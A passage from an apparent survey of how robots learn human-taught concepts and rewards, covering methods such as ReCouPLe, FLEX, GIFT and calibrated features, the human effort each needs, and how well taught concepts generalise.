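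Code is one way to ground a phrase, and comparisons between behaviours are another. In Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, each comparison states which of two trajectories is better and gives a reason, such as "the cube is larger". The method, ReCouPLe, has one network that turns a trajectory into an embedding φ, and a language network that turns the reason into a list of numbers ψ of the same length. It then splits the embedding into a part that points along the reason and a remainder:

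φ∥ = (φ · ψ / ‖ψ‖²) ψ and φ⊥ = φ − φ∥

The reward is θ · φ, where θ represents the task description. Suppose θ is (1, 0.5), φ is (3, 1) for the preferred trajectory and (1, 4) for the other, and ψ, which represents the stated reason, is (1, 0). The parts along ψ contribute rewards of 3 and 1, which favor the preferred trajectory, while the remainders contribute 0.5 and 2, which favor the other. One version of ReCouPLe adds the squared difference between the remainders, 2.25, to the loss, so training shrinks this difference and the choice is explained by the part along the stated reason.

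The researchers tested this with a simulated arm that had to handle the larger of two cubes. During training, the larger cube was always red in the picking task and always blue in the placing task. They then swapped the colours. The reward trained with reasons ranked 82 per cent of the new picking trajectories correctly, compared with 60 per cent for the reward trained without them. In a similar test with camera images, the figures were 71 and 17 per cent. Because 17 per cent is much worse than guessing, the reward trained without reasons must have learned to rely on colour.

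Reasons helped even when only a quarter of the comparisons had one; accuracy for picking was then 78 per cent. But in one four-task test, accuracy for pulling a cube fell from 91 to 86 per cent with reasons. A program generated all the preferences and reasons, and in the colour tests the reason was always true and complete. A person who says "because it was quicker" may have had something else in mind too.

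In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), annotators watch two videos of a robot, name the aspects they consider important, such as speed or hygiene, and say which video is better on each. A vision-language model, which processes images and text, learns from these answers to score a video for any given phrase. Because the phrase is an input, the model can learn that "speed" and "fast" mean nearly the same thing.

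When the robot's task was to move toast to a plate, annotators used 41 different labels in 295 comparisons of video pairs. The labels changed as the robot improved. When it was learning to fold shorts, annotators first judged whether each fold had happened, and later paid attention to wrinkles. Across four tasks on a real robot, this method did 38 percentage points better on average than the next-best method.

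Comparisons can ground concepts that are hard to express in code. For example, it would be hard to write a function that computes "carefulness" from a list of joint positions. However, people have to make comparisons for each new kind of label, while GPT-4o can write the laptop function without any labelled examples.

### What the words and the code leave out

A generated function can use only the quantities in its input. FLEX gives it the robot's positions and orientations along a whole path, plus a file that describes the scene. The function can therefore compute speed, which can't be computed from the single-moment inputs in the feature-trace experiments. But, like PCB's classifiers, it can't distinguish a full cup from an empty one unless its input records the difference. Without that information, GPT-4o could still write a function called "full cup near laptop", but it would return the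 same value whether the cup was full or empty.

The scene file also contains much of the knowledge needed to generalise. In FLEX's experiments, it listed the laptop as rectangular, metal and electronic, and the phone as lightweight, metal and electronic. GPT-4o had to choose "electronic" over "metal", which also fits both objects, but it didn't have to recognise from a camera image that the phone was electronic. In someone's kitchen, other software would have to supply these properties.

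Some details of the concept can come from example code in the prompt rather than from the owner's words or the demonstrations. In FLEX's prompt for the arm, the example code counts an object only when the hand is within 40 centimetres of it. If GPT-4o copies that number, an owner who minds the hand being near an object only within 20 centimetres gets the wrong feature, and changing the feature's weight can't correct it. One way to avoid this is to fit the numbers to demonstrations, as SYNAPSE does in its programs.

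The example code also averages over all matching objects. Suppose the weight was set when the laptop was the only device on the table. If nine more devices then appear out of reach at the far end, hovering over the laptop incurs only a tenth of the original penalty.

ALGAE and FLEX both acknowledge that common sense is a poor guide to unusual preferences. Suppose the owner wants coffee kept away from a wooden bowl because the bowl belonged to a grandparent. FLEX's scene file describes a bowl as wooden, lightweight, round and dishware, but none of these properties captures the reason. If GPT-4o widened the feature to "dishware", the arm would also avoid the plates and cups. The owner could explain about the grandparent, but the code would still need a way to recognise heirlooms.

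Other concepts are hard to put into words. FLEX's researchers expect difficulty with fast movements and with soft objects such as cloth, whose relevant features people may not be able to name. Someone who can't describe how two objects should be arranged may still be able to demonstrate it, and Ngui and colleagues propose moving the objects themselves to teach such concepts. Someone who feels uneasy around the arm without knowing why can't describe the problem to FLEX, but could still compare videos.

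### What stronger language models would change

ALGAE and FLEX both used GPT-4o, and much stronger models now exist. A newer model would probably make fewer wrong edits and write more reliable code. It should also be better at reading paths as raw numbers, which matters for ALGAE because each path of the simulated arm consists of 2,037 numbers. It might recognise from a camera image that a phone is electronic, so nobody would have to list the properties by hand.

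A stronger model can't recover information that is in neither the instruction nor the demonstration. Hwang and colleagues tested this with deliberately vague instructions for their Masked IRL system, such as "Stay away" or "Table". They gave GPT-5, a newer model than GPT-4o, the instruction, the demonstrated path and the shortest path between the same points, and asked it to complete the instruction. Its suggestions included the intended meaning 76.4 per cent of the time, even though each preference concerned only one of three objects.

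The completed instructions helped GPT-4o choose the relevant parts of the state. Of the numbers it marked, 53 per cent were relevant with vague instructions, 71 per cent with GPT-5's completed versions, and 79 per cent with clear instructions. A better model than GPT-5 might close more of this gap, but "Stay away" remains ambiguous to any reader if the path happens to avoid both the laptop and the person.

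The choice of model may matter less when a program can test each attempt. In *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes an entire reward function from demonstrations, without a description of the task. A program checks whether the function gives high values to the expert's states and low values to others, then returns the failures to the model for another attempt. On four simulated walking and hopping bodies, GPT-4o and Qwen3-Coder-30B, an openly available coding model, produced rewards of similar quality, each after about 2,000 calls per task. This test can catch faulty code, but a function that relies on a coincidence in the demonstrations can still pass.

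Only the owner can say whether a feature correctly captures an unusual preference, so the agent needs a way to decide when to ask. The preference-conditioned version of LGA asks when GPT-4's probabilities are spread out. A model that better predicts what most people want may be more confident that coffee belongs far from a laptop, and therefore less likely to ask an owner who likes an espresso cup right beside it.

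## How much human effort does each method cost?

Users of FLEX typed one sentence per correction, users of FERL gave ten traces per concept, and PCB's simulated teacher answered about 500 yes-or-no questions. An owner can't tell from these counts which method takes the least work, because a trace probably takes longer than a yes-or-no answer, and a single sentence is enough only because engineers have already connected a language model to a description of the scene. A fair comparison would also measure the time, mental effort and skill each method requires of the person teaching, and how much engineers have to prepare.

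### The fewest examples that could work

However well a person chooses labelled examples, there is a minimum number they need. Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, called this minimum the teaching dimension. They imagine a learner that starts with a class C of possible concepts and discards every concept that contradicts an example. A set of examples teaches the concept c if only c is left. The teaching dimension is the size of the smallest such set for whichever concept needs the most examples:

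TD(C) = max over c in C of (size of the smallest set of examples that leaves only c)

Suppose the coffee arm can move the cup along a one-metre line leading away from the laptop. The owner objects to every position up to some boundary and to none beyond it. The arm starts with the information that there is one boundary and has to locate it to within a centimetre.

- If the arm asks about random positions, n labels leave gaps of about 1/n metres on average, so it needs on the order of 100 labels.
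- If the arm always asks about the middle of the stretch that could still contain the boundary, each answer halves that stretch. Seven answers reduce it to 100/2⁷, or about 0.8, centimetres.
- If the owner knows where the boundary is and picks the examples, two are enough: one position they mind and one they don't, a centimetre apart on either side of the boundary.

Zhu, Singla and colleagues (2018), in *An Overview of Machine Teaching*, make the same comparison for a precision of one part in a thousand. The learner then needs about 1,000 random labels or 10 well-chosen questions, but the teacher still needs only two examples. (No finite set of examples can fix a boundary on a continuous line exactly, so the two examples teach it only to the chosen precision.)

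The minimum number of examples can stay low even if the agent considers many features. *Mixed Initiative Active Learning* notes that if the arm considers n yes-or-no features, and the concept holds when r of them all have the right value, the teaching dimension is min(r + 2, n + 1). If the owner minds an open cup above the laptop, r is 2, so four examples are enough whether the arm considers ten features or a thousand. Two of them show an open cup above the laptop and differ in everything else, which rules out all the other features. The third shows a closed cup above the laptop, and the fourth shows an open cup somewhere else. But the owner would have to know every feature the arm considers to make the first two examples differ in everything else.

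Some very simple concepts take many examples to teach. In an example adapted from Goldman and Kearns, the owner minds either exactly one of 100 marked spots on the table or none of them. If they mind spot 37, they only need to show the arm that spot. If they mind none, they have to show it all 100, because any spot they left out could still be the bad one. If the arm knew from the start that there was a bad spot, one example would always be enough. The minimum effort therefore depends on both the concept and what else the learner thinks possible.

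### How people choose examples

Khan, Zhu and Mutlu, in *How Do Humans Teach*, tested whether people pick the two examples at the boundary. They asked 31 people to teach a humanoid robot which objects are "graspable", meaning that someone can pick them up with one hand. Each participant first arranged photographs of objects along a ruler from least to most graspable and labelled each one. They then held up photographs for the robot, using as few as they felt necessary. (The robot only followed movement with its gaze and learned nothing, but the participants didn't know this.)

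Twenty people began with the most graspable object and six with the least graspable. Nobody began at their own boundary between graspable and not graspable. Most said they had wanted to start with clear examples. People used about eight examples on average, although two would have been enough in theory.

Starting with clear examples can make sense if the learner doesn't yet know which feature matters. Khan and colleagues model a learner that considers rules about one feature at a time and picks at random among the rules that fit. Suppose it considers ten features, each running from 0 to 1, and only one is relevant, with its boundary at 0.5. Two objects differ on average by a third in each of the nine irrelevant features, or by 3 in total. If the teacher shows the two most extreme objects, they differ by 1 in the relevant feature, and the learner picks a rule about that feature with a probability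 of 1/(1 + 3), or 25 per cent. If the teacher instead shows two objects 0.01 apart at the boundary, the probability is about 0.3 per cent. The learner's expected error on new objects is then 50 per cent, the same as guessing, compared with 44 per cent after the extreme pair.

Feature traces also start at an extreme, so they may suit people better than a method that relies on them to pick borderline cases.

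People often choose examples poorly even when they know what kind of rule the learner is looking for. *The Label Complexity of Mixed-Initiative Classifier Training* (Suh, Zhu and Amershi, 2016) describes an online experiment in which 481 participants taught a robot assistant which car prices were acceptable. In one task, prices ranged from $10,000 to $30,000 and the limit was $19,000. Two examples are enough to teach this limit ($19,000 is acceptable and $19,001 is not), while a program that chooses its own questions needs 14. When people chose all the examples, 12 out of 38 gave only the two needed. Another 15 stopped before giving enough information to determine the limit, and 11 gave more examples than necessary.

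Results were better when the person and the program shared the work. The person could offer up to two examples, and the program then asked for any information it still lacked. Half the participants were finished after their own two examples, the average was 6.6, and nobody could stop too early.

In another task, prices ranged from $500 to $1,500, and only those from $1,260 to $1,360 were acceptable. The program needed 26 questions when it worked alone, including 14 to find the first acceptable price. If a person names one acceptable price at the start, the program can skip that search. One example should also make the search unnecessary for the rare concepts that PCB and PRESCA were designed for. If the owner places the cup above the laptop once, the arm has a positive example to explore from.

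People can also learn to teach better. After the program showed participants the best examples for a different price limit, more of them chose the smallest possible set. The program can work out those examples without knowing the participants' own limit. Maya Cakmak, who studies how robots ask questions, told Georgia Tech (2012) that people teach robots poorly because they don't understand how robots learn. But training takes time. FERL's participants, for example, had a practice session before they taught the concepts that counted.

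### From counts to minutes

Suh and colleagues also timed their participants. People labelled 17.3 prices per minute when the program chose them, but only 2.8 when they had to think of the prices themselves. The whole task still took about a minute either way, 63 seconds with the program's questions and 56.5 seconds with the person's own examples. The 56.5-second figure may be too low, because it seems to include people who stopped too early.

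For robot concepts, Bobu and colleagues make one direct comparison in their PCB work. An expert can label 100 states in 2 minutes but needs 10 minutes to answer 100 demonstration queries, which involve arranging each scene as well as labelling it. That is 1.2 seconds per label and 6 seconds per scene, so the robot has to learn as much from one scene as from five labels for the scene to be worth the time.

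Whether it does depends partly on how rare the concept is. Suppose the robot needs 100 positive examples of a concept that holds in 7.4 per cent of random states, the average for the seven rarer concepts in the PCB experiments. At the expert's pace:

- Labelling random states takes about 1,350 answers, or 27 minutes.
- Arranging 100 positive scenes takes 10 minutes.
- If the robot alters earlier positives and half of the new states are positive too, labelling takes 200 answers, or 4 minutes.

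In this example, demonstration queries are faster than random label queries but slower than well-chosen ones.

At the same pace of one scene every 1.2 seconds, PCB's 500 labels would take ten minutes, but a newcomer might not be able to judge scenes that fast, or might make more mistakes.

A physical robot also takes time to ask. In the study by Cakmak and Thomaz, the robot needed 14.1 seconds to act out a label query, and people answered in 3.3 seconds. A demonstration query took the robot 7.4 seconds and the person 24.1. A demonstration therefore takes about seven times as long as a label to answer, but less than twice as long (31.4 seconds versus 17.4) if we include the person's wait for the question.

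These queries were about whole movements, such as pouring cereal, so their times don't apply directly to PCB's still scenes. But if each of PCB's 500 labels took 17.4 seconds, labeling would take almost two and a half hours instead of ten minutes. PCB's short labeling time therefore depends on a simulator that can display a new scene almost instantly.

Some teaching happens during work the person would do anyway. Participants in the CLEA study spent roughly 11 minutes trying out options, but little of this was extra work because they were already designing the robot's signals.

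### Which questions are easy to answer?

Questions that people answer quickly can still take a lot of thought. In Cakmak and Thomaz's study, people took 7.2 seconds on average to answer feature queries such as "Can I pour at different heights?" The average fell to 4.1 seconds, close to the time for a label query, when the researchers left out cases where someone had misunderstood and the experimenter had to repeat the question. But one participant said the feature question "actually made me think", unlike the label question. Participants also slightly favored label queries when they ranked the questions by ease.

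Cakmak and Thomaz also cite earlier findings that people don't enjoy a constant stream of questions and sometimes ignore those they consider bad. A method that needs 500 answers may therefore never get all of them. Researchers could record how many people finish and measure mental load with a questionnaire such as NASA's Task Load Index, which asks people to rate effort and frustration.

Error rates are also a rough sign of how well people are coping. In Suh and colleagues' study, teaching was faster when the program chose which prices to label, but participants labelled 4 per cent of them wrongly, compared with 2.2 per cent when they chose the prices themselves. The researchers suspect that people pay less attention to examples the program picks.

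Asking people a second question about a comparison can make the comparison easier. In *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018), people compared two ways for a car to drive, then said which feature, such as speed or distance to other cars, was most responsible for their preference. In a pilot study, the researchers estimated β, which in the noisily rational model measures how consistently people's comparisons follow their own rewards. It was 1.6 for comparisons alone and 5.65 with the feature question. If one trajectory's reward is 0.5 higher, a person with a β of 1.6 prefers it about 69 per cent of the time, and a person with a β of 5.65 about 94 per cent of the time.

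The second question, about features, may not explain all of the improvement, because the program also chose pairs that differed in fewer features when it planned to ask that question. In the main study, ten people answered 20 queries of each type, and they preferred the driving learned with feature questions 74 per cent of the time. But 20 queries with a feature question contain up to 40 answers, so the two methods didn't require equal effort. In simulation, learning improved when people could skip a feature question they were unsure about. These results only concern learning the weights of features, since people could only choose from features the car already had.

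### Showing and telling

People may give better demonstrations when they know someone will learn from them. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, first published in 2016) tested this with about 60 people on a grid of coloured tiles. Stepping on each of three colours was either safe or lost the participant 2 points, and participants knew which colours were safe. Those who only had to reach the goal mostly took efficient routes. Others knew another person would use their path to work out which colours were safe. They visited a greater variety of safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when white ones were just as safe, and sometimes looped back and forth between two colours. They returned to a tile 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for the first group.

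A standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm recovered the rewards better from these paths, even though it had no model of a person trying to teach. The demonstrators had to take some extra steps and give some thought to what an observer would conclude. The algorithm already had a feature for each colour, though, so the better demonstrations only helped it set the weights.

Telling can be quicker than showing, but the teacher and learner need to perceive the same things. In a game studied by Sumers, Ho and Griffiths (2020), in *Show or Tell?*, a learner steered a character to collect objects whose values depended on shape and colour. A teacher who knew the values could either type messages or play the same level while the learner watched. The learners' average scores were:

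- 100 with messages and 98 with demonstrations, when the teacher could see the shapes and colours
- 59 with messages and 105 with demonstrations, when the teacher could see only the values
- 59 with no teacher at all

A teacher who couldn't see the colours could only write things like "top left corner is the best", which didn't help in the next round. A similar problem arises if a robot's owner says "laptop" and the robot has only unlabelled coordinates. FLEX avoids this because its scene file lists each object by name.

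When teachers and learners could both see the shapes and colours, messages conveyed combinations of the two better than demonstrations did. Only learners who received these messages gave enough weight to the most valuable pairing of colour and shape, while those who watched demonstrations more often favoured circles of any colour. In *Show or tell?*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023) went on to study when and why language outperforms demonstration.

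### What each method needs

The table compares what a person does in each method and what must be in place beforehand. Most methods also need demonstrations, corrections or comparisons to set the weight of the taught feature. A dash means no timing is available.

| Method | What the person does | Amount reported | Time | Teacher | Hidden requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations for a reward network | Performs the whole task | Up to 10 demonstrations for one concept, 30 for three | – | Experts | Known object positions, varied scenes |
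| Feature traces (FERL) | Guides the arm from more of the concept to less | 10 traces per concept | – | Experts and 12 users | Known object positions, a choice of relevant inputs |
| Label queries (PCB) | Answers yes or no | 500 labels and 3 feature questions | 10 minutes at an expert's pace | Simulated | Simulator, aligned 3D models |
| Demonstration queries (PCB) | Arranges and labels scenes | 200 to 300 scenes and 3 feature questions | 20 to 30 minutes at an expert's pace | Simulated | Simulator in which people can move objects |
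| Labels found through a related concept (PRESCA) | Gives a causal link, labels states, draws boxes | 303 to 382 labels, up to 30 boxes | – | Simulated | Related concept, causal knowledge |
| Edited scenes (DFA) | Demonstrates after a failure, says whether the edited concept matters | 1 demonstration and 1 answer per failure | – | 20 users for the answers, simulated demonstrations | List of concepts, image editor |
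| Similarity questions (SIRL) | Picks the two most similar of three trajectories | 100 answers from each of 10 people | – | 10 users | Known object positions, prepared trajectories |
| Video rankings (RAPL) | Ranks three videos | 20 rankings | – | 1 user | Pretrained vision network, 100 demonstrations |
| Exploration (CLEA) | Tries out options | About 73 options per person | About 11 minutes | 25 users | Large database of options |
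| Contrasts for a language model (ALGAE) | Demonstrates the task | 3 demonstrations per task on a real robot | – | Researchers | Language model, description of the scene |
| Typed corrections (FLEX) | Types a sentence | 1 sentence per correction | – | 12 users, expert demonstrations for the weights | Language model, list of object properties |

The effort produces a different result in each method. PCB's 500 labels produce a concept that works from camera data, whereas FERL's ten traces produce one that needs exact object positions. The 1,000 answers given to SIRL improve a representation that many later rewards can use, but they don't produce a named feature.

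Typed corrections probably take the least of the user's time. Typing "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" takes about ten seconds at an ordinary speed. But someone had to write the prompts, connect the language model to the robot and list every object's properties beforehand, and someone still has to give demonstrations to set the weight.

Preparation is worthwhile if enough people benefit. Suppose engineers spend 40 hours building a simulator that saves each user 20 minutes per concept. Once users have taught 120 concepts, the simulator has saved as much time as it took to build. A company that sells thousands of robots would reach that number easily, but a laboratory with one robot might do better with a method that needs less preparation and takes longer to use. Zhu and colleagues' general definition of machine teaching allows for such choices, because the teacher minimises the learner's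 remaining error plus a weighted teaching cost, which doesn't have to be the number of examples.

### The effort of working out what one wants

Most of these studies don't count the effort of deciding what to teach. Suh and colleagues told participants the exact price limit, Ho and colleagues told theirs which tiles were safe, and the FERL researchers specified each concept. An owner with only a vague objection first has to work out what is wrong.

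In Khan and colleagues' experiment, participants used their own judgement of what was graspable, and they had to sort and label all the photographs before they taught the robot anything. The researchers also allowed for an ambiguous region, where a participant might label an object "not graspable" despite having ranked it above one they labelled "graspable". Two examples can't convey a concept that has no sharp boundary, however carefully the person chooses them.

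People may also be wrong about what they want. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* cites a study in which people thought they wanted a self-driving car to drive the way they did, but preferred a more defensive one. Such a person could teach their own driving style quickly and accurately, then have to start again after the first ride. To measure this extra effort, researchers could let people teach their own preferences, start timing when they first object to the robot's behaviour, and record how often they change an answer.

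## How far does a taught concept hold beyond the teaching examples?

After an owner teaches the coffee arm to keep away from the laptop, the laptop may move, a phone may take its place, or the cup may be empty. Teaching is worth the effort only if the arm's concept still matches the owner's in these new situations.

### Five tests

These changes amount to five tests, in roughly increasing order of difficulty:

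- New states in the same scene: the laptop stays where it was, but the cup is in a position that no example included.
- Moved objects: the laptop is now at the other end of the table.
- New kinds of object: there is a phone on the table, and no example contained one.
- New circumstances: the objects are familiar, but the cup is empty, so it no longer matters how close it is to the laptop.
- New tasks or users: the arm waters plants instead of carrying coffee, or a second person starts using it.

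Geometry is enough for the arm to apply the concept to new cup positions and a moved laptop. Applying it to a phone requires some knowledge of what objects are, and applying it to an empty cup requires knowing why the owner objected. Even a perfect copy of the first owner's concept may be wrong for a second user.

| Method | Tests reported |
|---|---|
| Feature traces (FERL) | New states, moved objects |
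| Traces made by moving objects | New states, moved objects, open and closed cups (both taught) |
| Label queries (PCB) | New states, moved objects, some new real objects (no success rates) |
| Labels found through a related concept (PRESCA) | None outside the ten training maps |
| Similarity questions (SIRL) | New preferences, a new user |
| Exploration (CLEA) | New users |
| Contrasts for a language model (ALGAE) | Moved goals and objects |
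| Typed corrections (FLEX) | Moved objects, new kinds of object |
| Preferences with reasons (ReCouPLe) | Swapped colours, a new task |
| Intent matching (GIFT) | Moved objects, new kinds of object |
| Calibrated features | New states, varied circumstances, new preferences |

None of these methods has been through all five tests. Only FLEX and GIFT have measured results on new kinds of object, and both rely on a language model. Calibrated features worked well when circumstances varied, but the stove, laptop and person stayed in the same places throughout those experiments.

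### Why taught concepts fail

A feature can pass an easy test and fail a harder one because it tracks something that accompanied the concept in the examples, not the concept itself. Suppose the laptop was in the same spot in every example. "Close to the laptop" and "close to that spot" then have the same value in every state of that scene, so either feature could have zero error on a test of 10,000 new cup positions. If the owner later moves the laptop, the arm may avoid the empty spot and carry coffee over the keyboard.

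Ngui and colleagues warn that a network can learn a fixed place on the table even when its inputs describe the scene by relative positions, because it can use a large object, such as the table itself, as a proxy for absolute position. In their test with a laptop beside a cup, moving the laptop during teaching helped, but their graph-based models still gave high values to too wide an area around it.

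The examples may also leave out the states that matter, which Merker and colleagues address by requesting new demonstrations. Questions chosen at random can leave such gaps too. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues simulated a person who wanted the robot to keep away from a stove only when its heat was above zero. The program drew the heat at random between 0 and 1, so exactly 0 almost never came up, and the robot failed to learn that distance doesn't matter when the stove is off. This failure didn't appear in their study with real people, which used eight separate heat levels. If those levels were equally common, about 25 of the 200 states in 100 questions would have shown the stove off.

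Even with good coverage, the agent may learn a concept that is too narrow or too broad. Examples that contain only a laptop fit "laptops", "electronics" and "things that water damages" equally well. An example with a phone can show whether the concept extends beyond laptops, and one with a paper notebook can distinguish "electronics" from "things that water damages". More laptops, or the same laptop in more places, won't help the agent choose between these concepts.

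### An agent looks for the feature's mistakes

A classifier's accuracy on randomly chosen states is weak evidence that it will be right about the state an agent chooses. Suppose the arm has to put a cup down as near as possible to its owner, who is working at the laptop. There are 1,000 possible positions, and the owner considers 200 of them too close to the laptop. A classifier flags 190 of these and misses 10. It also wrongly flags 40 of the other 800, so it is right about 950 positions, or 95 per cent.

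The reward falls by 1 for each metre between the cup and the owner, and by 10 if the cup is too close to the laptop. The arm computes the learned reward from the classifier's flags. Three of the positions are:

| Position | Distance to owner | Too close to laptop? | Flagged? | Learned reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 m | Yes | Yes | −10.2 | −10.2 |
| B | 0.3 m | Yes | No | −0.3 | −10.3 |
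| C | 0.6 m | No | No | −0.6 | −0.6 |

If B has the highest learned reward of all the positions, the arm will choose it every time. If the arm instead picked at random from the 770 unflagged positions, it would choose a bad one only 1.3 per cent of the time.

A planner that compares more options has more chances to find a mistake in the classifier, as in PCB's searches for the best position. Suppose C is the best position that is both acceptable and unflagged, and 30 unacceptable positions are nearer to the owner. If the classifier has a 5 per cent chance of failing to flag each one, independently of the others, the probability that it misses at least one is 79 per cent. With 100 such positions, the probability is over 99 per cent. Real errors tend to cluster, so the exact figures will differ.

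When the agent is avoiding a concept, the dangerous errors are the cases the feature misses, but when it is pursuing one, they are the states the feature wrongly accepts.

Optimisation can also break the correlation between a concept and the features that accompanied it in the teaching examples. Hwang and colleagues, in their work on preferences with reasons, call this a "Causal Goodhart" effect, in which the learned reward relies on something that correlates with the desired behaviour without causing it. For instance, a robot arm that has learned the angle of its hand instead of closeness to the laptop can raise its reward by turning its hand while the cup stays above the laptop.

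### Matching new objects to familiar ones

*GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) presents a system that handles new kinds of object by treating each one as if it were a familiar object with the same role. The system doesn't change the learned reward.

In one example, a person shows a robot how to pack a paintbrush for an art class, and the robot later finds modelling clay on the table. A method that compares appearances may match the paintbrush to a dish scrubber, and one that compares words may match it to a toothbrush. To recognize the clay as the right match, the robot has to know that the person was packing art supplies.

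GIFT uses GPT-4o in three steps:

1. GPT-4o receives the person's demonstrations and, for comparison, ordinary trajectories in the same scenes, such as the shortest path. Both are lists of named feature values, such as how close the paintbrush is to the backpack. GPT-4o proposes three motives that could explain the difference, with the likeliest first.
2. It turns these motives into short yes-or-no questions that group the objects. For the art class, one might be "Is this an art supply?"
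3. It matches each new object to a training object with the same role, or marks it as a "distractor".

The program then substitutes the familiar objects for the new ones and computes the reward as before:

R̃(ξ′) = R(f(ξ′))

Here ξ′ is a trajectory in the new scene, f makes the substitutions, and R is the reward the robot learned in training. The robot's own position and movement stay the same. Carrying the clay to the backpack therefore gets the same reward as carrying the paintbrush there would have.

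Which objects match can depend on what the person intends. If the person is setting aside painting supplies, a paintbrush matches watercolours and an easel, but not clay or a sketchbook.

The researchers compared GIFT with three other ways of matching objects. One used a vision network to compare pictures of the objects, another used a language network to compare their descriptions, and the third prompted GPT-4o for matches without giving it an intent. All of them applied the same learned reward after the substitution, so only the matching differed.

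A simulated seven-jointed arm had four tasks: carrying a mug without bringing liquid near water-sensitive objects, sweeping paper items away from a spill, packing a backpack, and putting things in a drawer. The backpack task had separate versions for art supplies and reading material, and the drawer task had separate versions for valuables and electronics. The researchers divided more than 50 objects between training and testing. They then measured, on 250 pairs of trajectories per scene, how often each method gave the higher reward to the trajectory the simulated person preferred.

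GIFT had the highest score in every task. It beat the next-best method by 7 per cent in the mug and sweeping tasks and by 20 per cent in the backpack and drawer tasks.

To see where the other methods failed, the researchers added misleading objects. Some had names similar to a training object's, some looked similar, and some belonged to sets that people could group in more than one way. For example, a metal paintbrush could be grouped with a wooden pencil as art supplies or with a screwdriver as metal things. The methods based on pictures and descriptions need a cut-off for how similar two objects must be. Even when the researchers used the correct answers to choose the best cut-off, these methods handled one kind of misleading object well and failed on another. Without an intent, GPT-4o often misclassified relevant objects as distractors. General knowledge was not enough, so the demonstrations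 had to show which similarity mattered.

GIFT also worked with demonstrations from a physical Franka arm. In two tasks with new objects, its reward favoured packing the modelling clay and storing an iPhone among the valuables.

These results support using intent for everyday categories. The researchers chose the intents, and no outside users taught the robot their own. Like FLEX, GIFT received the objects' names as text.

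Amin and colleagues also derive a limit on how much the substitution can distort the reward. Let K be the similarity of two states under the intent, from 0 to 1. If the reward never differs between two states by more than L × (1 − K), then

|R̃(ξ′) − R(ξ′)| ≤ L · Σ (1 − K)

With L = 2 and ten states that each have a similarity K of 0.9 to their match, the formula limits the distortion to at most 2. But GPT-4o makes all-or-nothing judgements, so K is 1 for every match and the limit is zero, even for a bad match. A bad match breaks the assumption behind the formula, so the limit does not protect against a misunderstood intent.

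### Learning when a feature matters

A familiar object can also matter more at some times than at others. A robot's hand can pass directly over a cold stove but should keep well away from a hot one. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues argue that the person's preference for safety is the same in both cases, and that the heat changes only how much the distance matters. Their method, released in 2025 and published in 2026, learns a calibrated feature, which adjusts an existing feature to the circumstances:

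φ′(s) = g(φ(s), s)

Here φ is the original feature (such as distance from the stove), s is the full state, and g is a small neural network that returns a number between 0 and 1. The relevant part of the state isn't labeled, so g has to learn to pick out the stove's heat from 23 numbers. When the stove is off, g should return the same value at every distance.

The network learns from contextual feature queries, in which a person compares two states and chooses the one where the robot better respects a named feature, given the circumstances. For distance from the laptop, the person might choose a state with an empty mug over one with a full mug close to the laptop. The network learns from "equal" answers which differences to ignore.

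An answer y is 1 if the person chooses the first state, 0 if they choose the second and 0.5 if the states are equal. With P as the Bradley–Terry probability of choosing the first, each answer has a loss of

ℓ = −y log P − (1 − y) log(1 − P)

The complete loss is

L = (1/n) · (λ · Σ ℓ over "equal" answers + Σ ℓ over the rest)

where n is the number of answers. The researchers set λ to 10. To see why the extra weight is useful, suppose the network increases the gap between two states' values from 0 to 0.5. If the person preferred the state with the higher value, the loss falls by 0.22. If they considered the states equal, it rises by only 0.03 before weighting, so without λ the network would have little reason to keep equal states together. (The researchers also add a small penalty for large outputs.)

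After learning the calibrated features, the robot asks ordinary preference questions to find their weights. The method cut the number of these questions to about a tenth. The comparison methods learned one shared representation from preference questions about 1, 10, 25 or 50 different rewards, then used it to learn new rewards.

The factor of ten doesn't count the earlier questions. Every method had already received 100 answers when one feature depended on the circumstances, or 300 when all three did. With one such feature, if a new reward then takes 10 questions with calibrated features and 100 without, the totals are 110 and 200, a saving of less than half. The advantage grows if the robot reuses the features for more rewards. For ten new rewards, the totals would be 200 and 1,100.

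With five preference questions, calibrated features ranked between 75 and 86 per cent of state pairs correctly, depending on the environment and the features. That was 4 to 15 percentage points more than the best comparison method. The gains were generally smaller when all three features depended on the circumstances. A simulated teacher answered all the questions, and in the tests where only one feature depended on the circumstances, the method was given that feature in advance.

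The researchers then asked 12 people, aged 22 to 65, to teach their own preferences for two features. One was the robot's distance from a person when it held a spoon, spatula, fork or knife, and the other was its distance from a stove at different heats. After a practice round, participants answered 100 queries for each feature, which the instructions said would take 8 to 10 minutes.

The participants then compared four versions of each feature without knowing which was which. One was the original, and the other three had been calibrated using 25, 50 or 100 of their answers. On a scale from 4 to 28, the original received an average rating of 12.3, and the calibrated versions received 19.4, 22.3 and 22.7, respectively. All the calibrated versions scored significantly higher than the original, and the benefit levelled off after about 50 answers.

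The participants had different preferences. For the utensils, six shared a general preference for keeping sharper ones farther away. Two others treated spoons and spatulas as equally sharp, and the remaining four each had a preference of their own, such as keeping every utensil out of their personal space. For the stove, seven shared a general preference and five had individual ones. One wanted the robot to stay at least half a countertop away whenever the stove was on, while another made an exception for a robot holding a spatula.

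One researcher grouped these written answers, partly by how much detail they gave, so some of the variation may come from how people described their wishes. Still, one person's calibrated feature would probably be wrong for some other participants. The study didn't measure this, because participants judged only the features they had taught.

### Cheap widening and what the person meant

A language model can extend a concept to new objects with almost no work from the owner. FLEX can extend a laptop feature to all electronics after a single sentence from the owner, and GIFT needs only the demonstrations. An owner who taught by labelling might instead have to label examples with a phone, a tablet and a camera.

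In GIFT, GPT-4o has to guess how broadly the owner means a concept to apply. It is instructed to describe categories rather than name particular objects. This suits someone who wants to protect all their electronics. But if an owner is worried about one laptop because it belongs to their employer, the instructions push GPT-4o towards a category the owner never had in mind. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that the level of abstraction can vary unpredictably and that GIFT has no way to hold back when it is unsure.

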